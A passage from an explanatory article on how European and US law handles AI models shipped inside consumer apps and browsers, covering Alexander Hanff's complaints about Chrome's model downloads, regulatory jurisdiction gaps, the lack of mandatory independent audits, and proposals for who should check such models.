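Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, said users could opt out. Hanff replied that the law requires them to opt in, and the text of the directive supports him on this point. An opt-out is enough only if Google didn't need consent. *Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l'IA embarquée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported that Google updated its documentation in August 2026 to explain the downloads and how to stop them. The update makes the practice more open but doesn't supply consent for earlier downloads.

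In March 2025, a German administrative court decided that websites need consent before loading Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing advertising and analytics code, because it stores a script on the visitor's device. This is the closest ruling PPC Land mentions, and it supports Hanff's argument. But unlike visitors reading a website, people who install a browser expect it to update itself. A lower German court's ruling also doesn't bind regulators elsewhere.

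Hanff's GDPR argument is weaker. He says Chrome processed personal data when it profiled each computer's hardware to decide whether to send the model. A regulator would first need to establish what Google received and whether it could link that to a person. Hanff also argues on That Privacy Guy that Chrome's old promise about keeping data off Google's servers was a misleading commercial practice if it was untrue, but nobody has shown that it was.

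No regulator appears to have acted on the download. Soon after Hanff published his findings, ConductAtlas reported no enforcement action, and a December 4, 2026 statement on AI from Ireland's Data Protection Commission doesn't mention the download.

A complaint Hanff made about another company suggests one reason such cases stall. In April 2026, he told Malta's regulator that Anthropic's desktop app was writing small configuration files into his browsers' folders without consent. The regulator sent the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European subsidiary. The GDPR allows this because one country's regulator can lead a case for the whole EU, but the ePrivacy Directive has no such system.

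The Maltese regulator said it could apply the ePrivacy rule only to companies established in Malta, and told Hanff to complain to the Irish regulator. According to That Privacy Guy, the Irish regulator had refused an earlier complaint from Hanff because he didn't live in Ireland. If both keep to those positions, a person in Malta has no regulator to complain to when a company based in Ireland stores a file on their computer.

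Other countries do enforce the rule against big companies. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million for using identifiers on people's devices to target App Store advertisements without proper consent. A French user who objected to Chrome's model might therefore have more success than a Maltese user.

### Does any law require an independent audit?

None of these laws requires an independent audit of a model in an ordinary consumer app. The AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, the maker of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment unless it has fully applied the official technical standards, in which case it can assess the system itself. For the other uses on the high-risk list, self-assessment is the normal procedure.

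The Cyber Resilience Act will also let the makers of ordinary apps assess their own products. Browsers and operating systems belong to a stricter class, but their makers can avoid an outside assessment by following approved standards.

The yearly independent audits under the Digital Services Act cover the platform's own duties. An auditor examining the App Store would look at how Apple manages risks across the store, not test the face model in one app. For TikTok and Instagram, the audit could in principle extend to a model in the app if the company's risk assessment had covered it. The GDPR allows data protection authorities to audit any controller but doesn't require them to.

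Some US rules require audits of other things. Starting in April 2028, California will require many large businesses to submit yearly cybersecurity audits, though the auditor may be an employee. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them. Lawmakers can therefore require this kind of test, but the New York rule covers only a narrow class of tools whose purpose the employer already knows.

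### Voluntary checks

The best-known voluntary scheme for phone apps comes from the App Defense Alliance. Google founded the alliance with three security companies in 2019, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation. Approved laboratories test apps against security requirements, and Google Play has displayed a badge on apps that pass.

The requirements draw on a public standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Version 2.1, from January 2024, has eight groups of controls, including ones for stored data, encryption, network connections and privacy. The privacy controls require developers to limit access to sensitive data and be open about how they use it. A laboratory applying them to the cartoon app might ask why it requests access to the whole photo library, or notice an undisclosed upload.

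But none of the eight groups covers what a model computes, whether it works equally well for different people or whether it contains a backdoor. One group even recommends making an app harder to analyze, both as a file and while it runs. That is sensible for a banking app that thieves might target, but similar defenses seem to have hidden parts of TikTok and Instagram from West and colleagues.

A voluntary scheme is also poorly suited to finding deliberate deception. A bank may pay for a badge because its customers worry about security, but the criminals behind SparkCat had no reason to submit their food delivery app to a laboratory.

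### Who should do the checking?

The argument for holding the developer responsible is that the developer chooses the components, decides what the app is for and makes money from it. Most current law also starts with the developer. If developers had to answer for everything in their apps, they would demand better information from suppliers, and suppliers that refused to provide it would lose business.

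That assumes developers have bargaining power, but a two-person studio buying from a large AI company has little or none. Many developers also seem to know little about the kits they already use. That Privacy Guy cites tests of 23,300 iPhone apps by the security company NowSecure in August 2025, in which 97% lacked the privacy declarations that Apple requires for third-party kits. A duty to understand the model inside a kit would be much harder to meet than a duty to include a declaration.

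If Apple and Google required a list of each model's outputs, even reluctant suppliers would have to produce one, because their customers couldn't publish apps without it. The 97% figure is a reason to doubt that the stores would enforce this strictly, since Apple had made those declarations mandatory more than a year earlier and evidently let many apps through without them. Giving stores more reasons to reject apps would also give more power to two companies that already decide which apps most people can install. Some critics would prefer to divide the checking among more organizations.

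Hanff proposes that a company that blocks independent audits of the software it distributes should share liability when that software processes data unlawfully, unless the company can show that it took effective steps to prevent this. Apple could avoid this liability by letting users see their apps' network traffic and giving accountable outsiders tools for auditing apps. Hanff has worked with Apple and praises its default privacy protections, which makes his criticism more persuasive.

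Research on iPhones supports his complaint. *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy* (2023) says Apple's closed technology has severely restricted independent analysis of the company's privacy claims. Before its authors' work, the last large study of privacy in iPhone apps was from 2013.

Criminals could use the same tools. If a setting let an auditor see everything an app did, a scammer on the phone could talk a victim into switching it on, and an abusive partner could switch it on secretly. Keeping it off by default, as Hanff suggests, would reduce this danger but not remove it. Shared liability could also make Apple wary of any unfamiliar app. The presumption would go well beyond *Fashion ID*, where the shop had chosen to embed one particular button for its own benefit.

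Regulators don't depend on app sales and can demand information that outsiders can't get, including a company's own account of what a model is for. They can also act before any harm occurs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train AI models on people's private messages and agreed not to after it objected.

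When a company doesn't give way, regulators can take years, far longer than Instagram took to replace its 512-concept model. In September 2026, the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million for handling location data unlawfully and unfairly, after an investigation that began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). The first complaints dated from 2018, according to the newspaper's *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

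These proposals can be combined. In the cartoon app's case, only the kit maker can easily list everything the model outputs, and only the studio can say why the app needs it. Apple could reject apps that lack either statement and check new versions of the model against both. A regulator could then pick a few apps each year, demand the weights and the code, and check whether the statements were true. These audits matter most for catching companies that lie, and they require the fewest new powers, because European data protection authorities can already carry them out.
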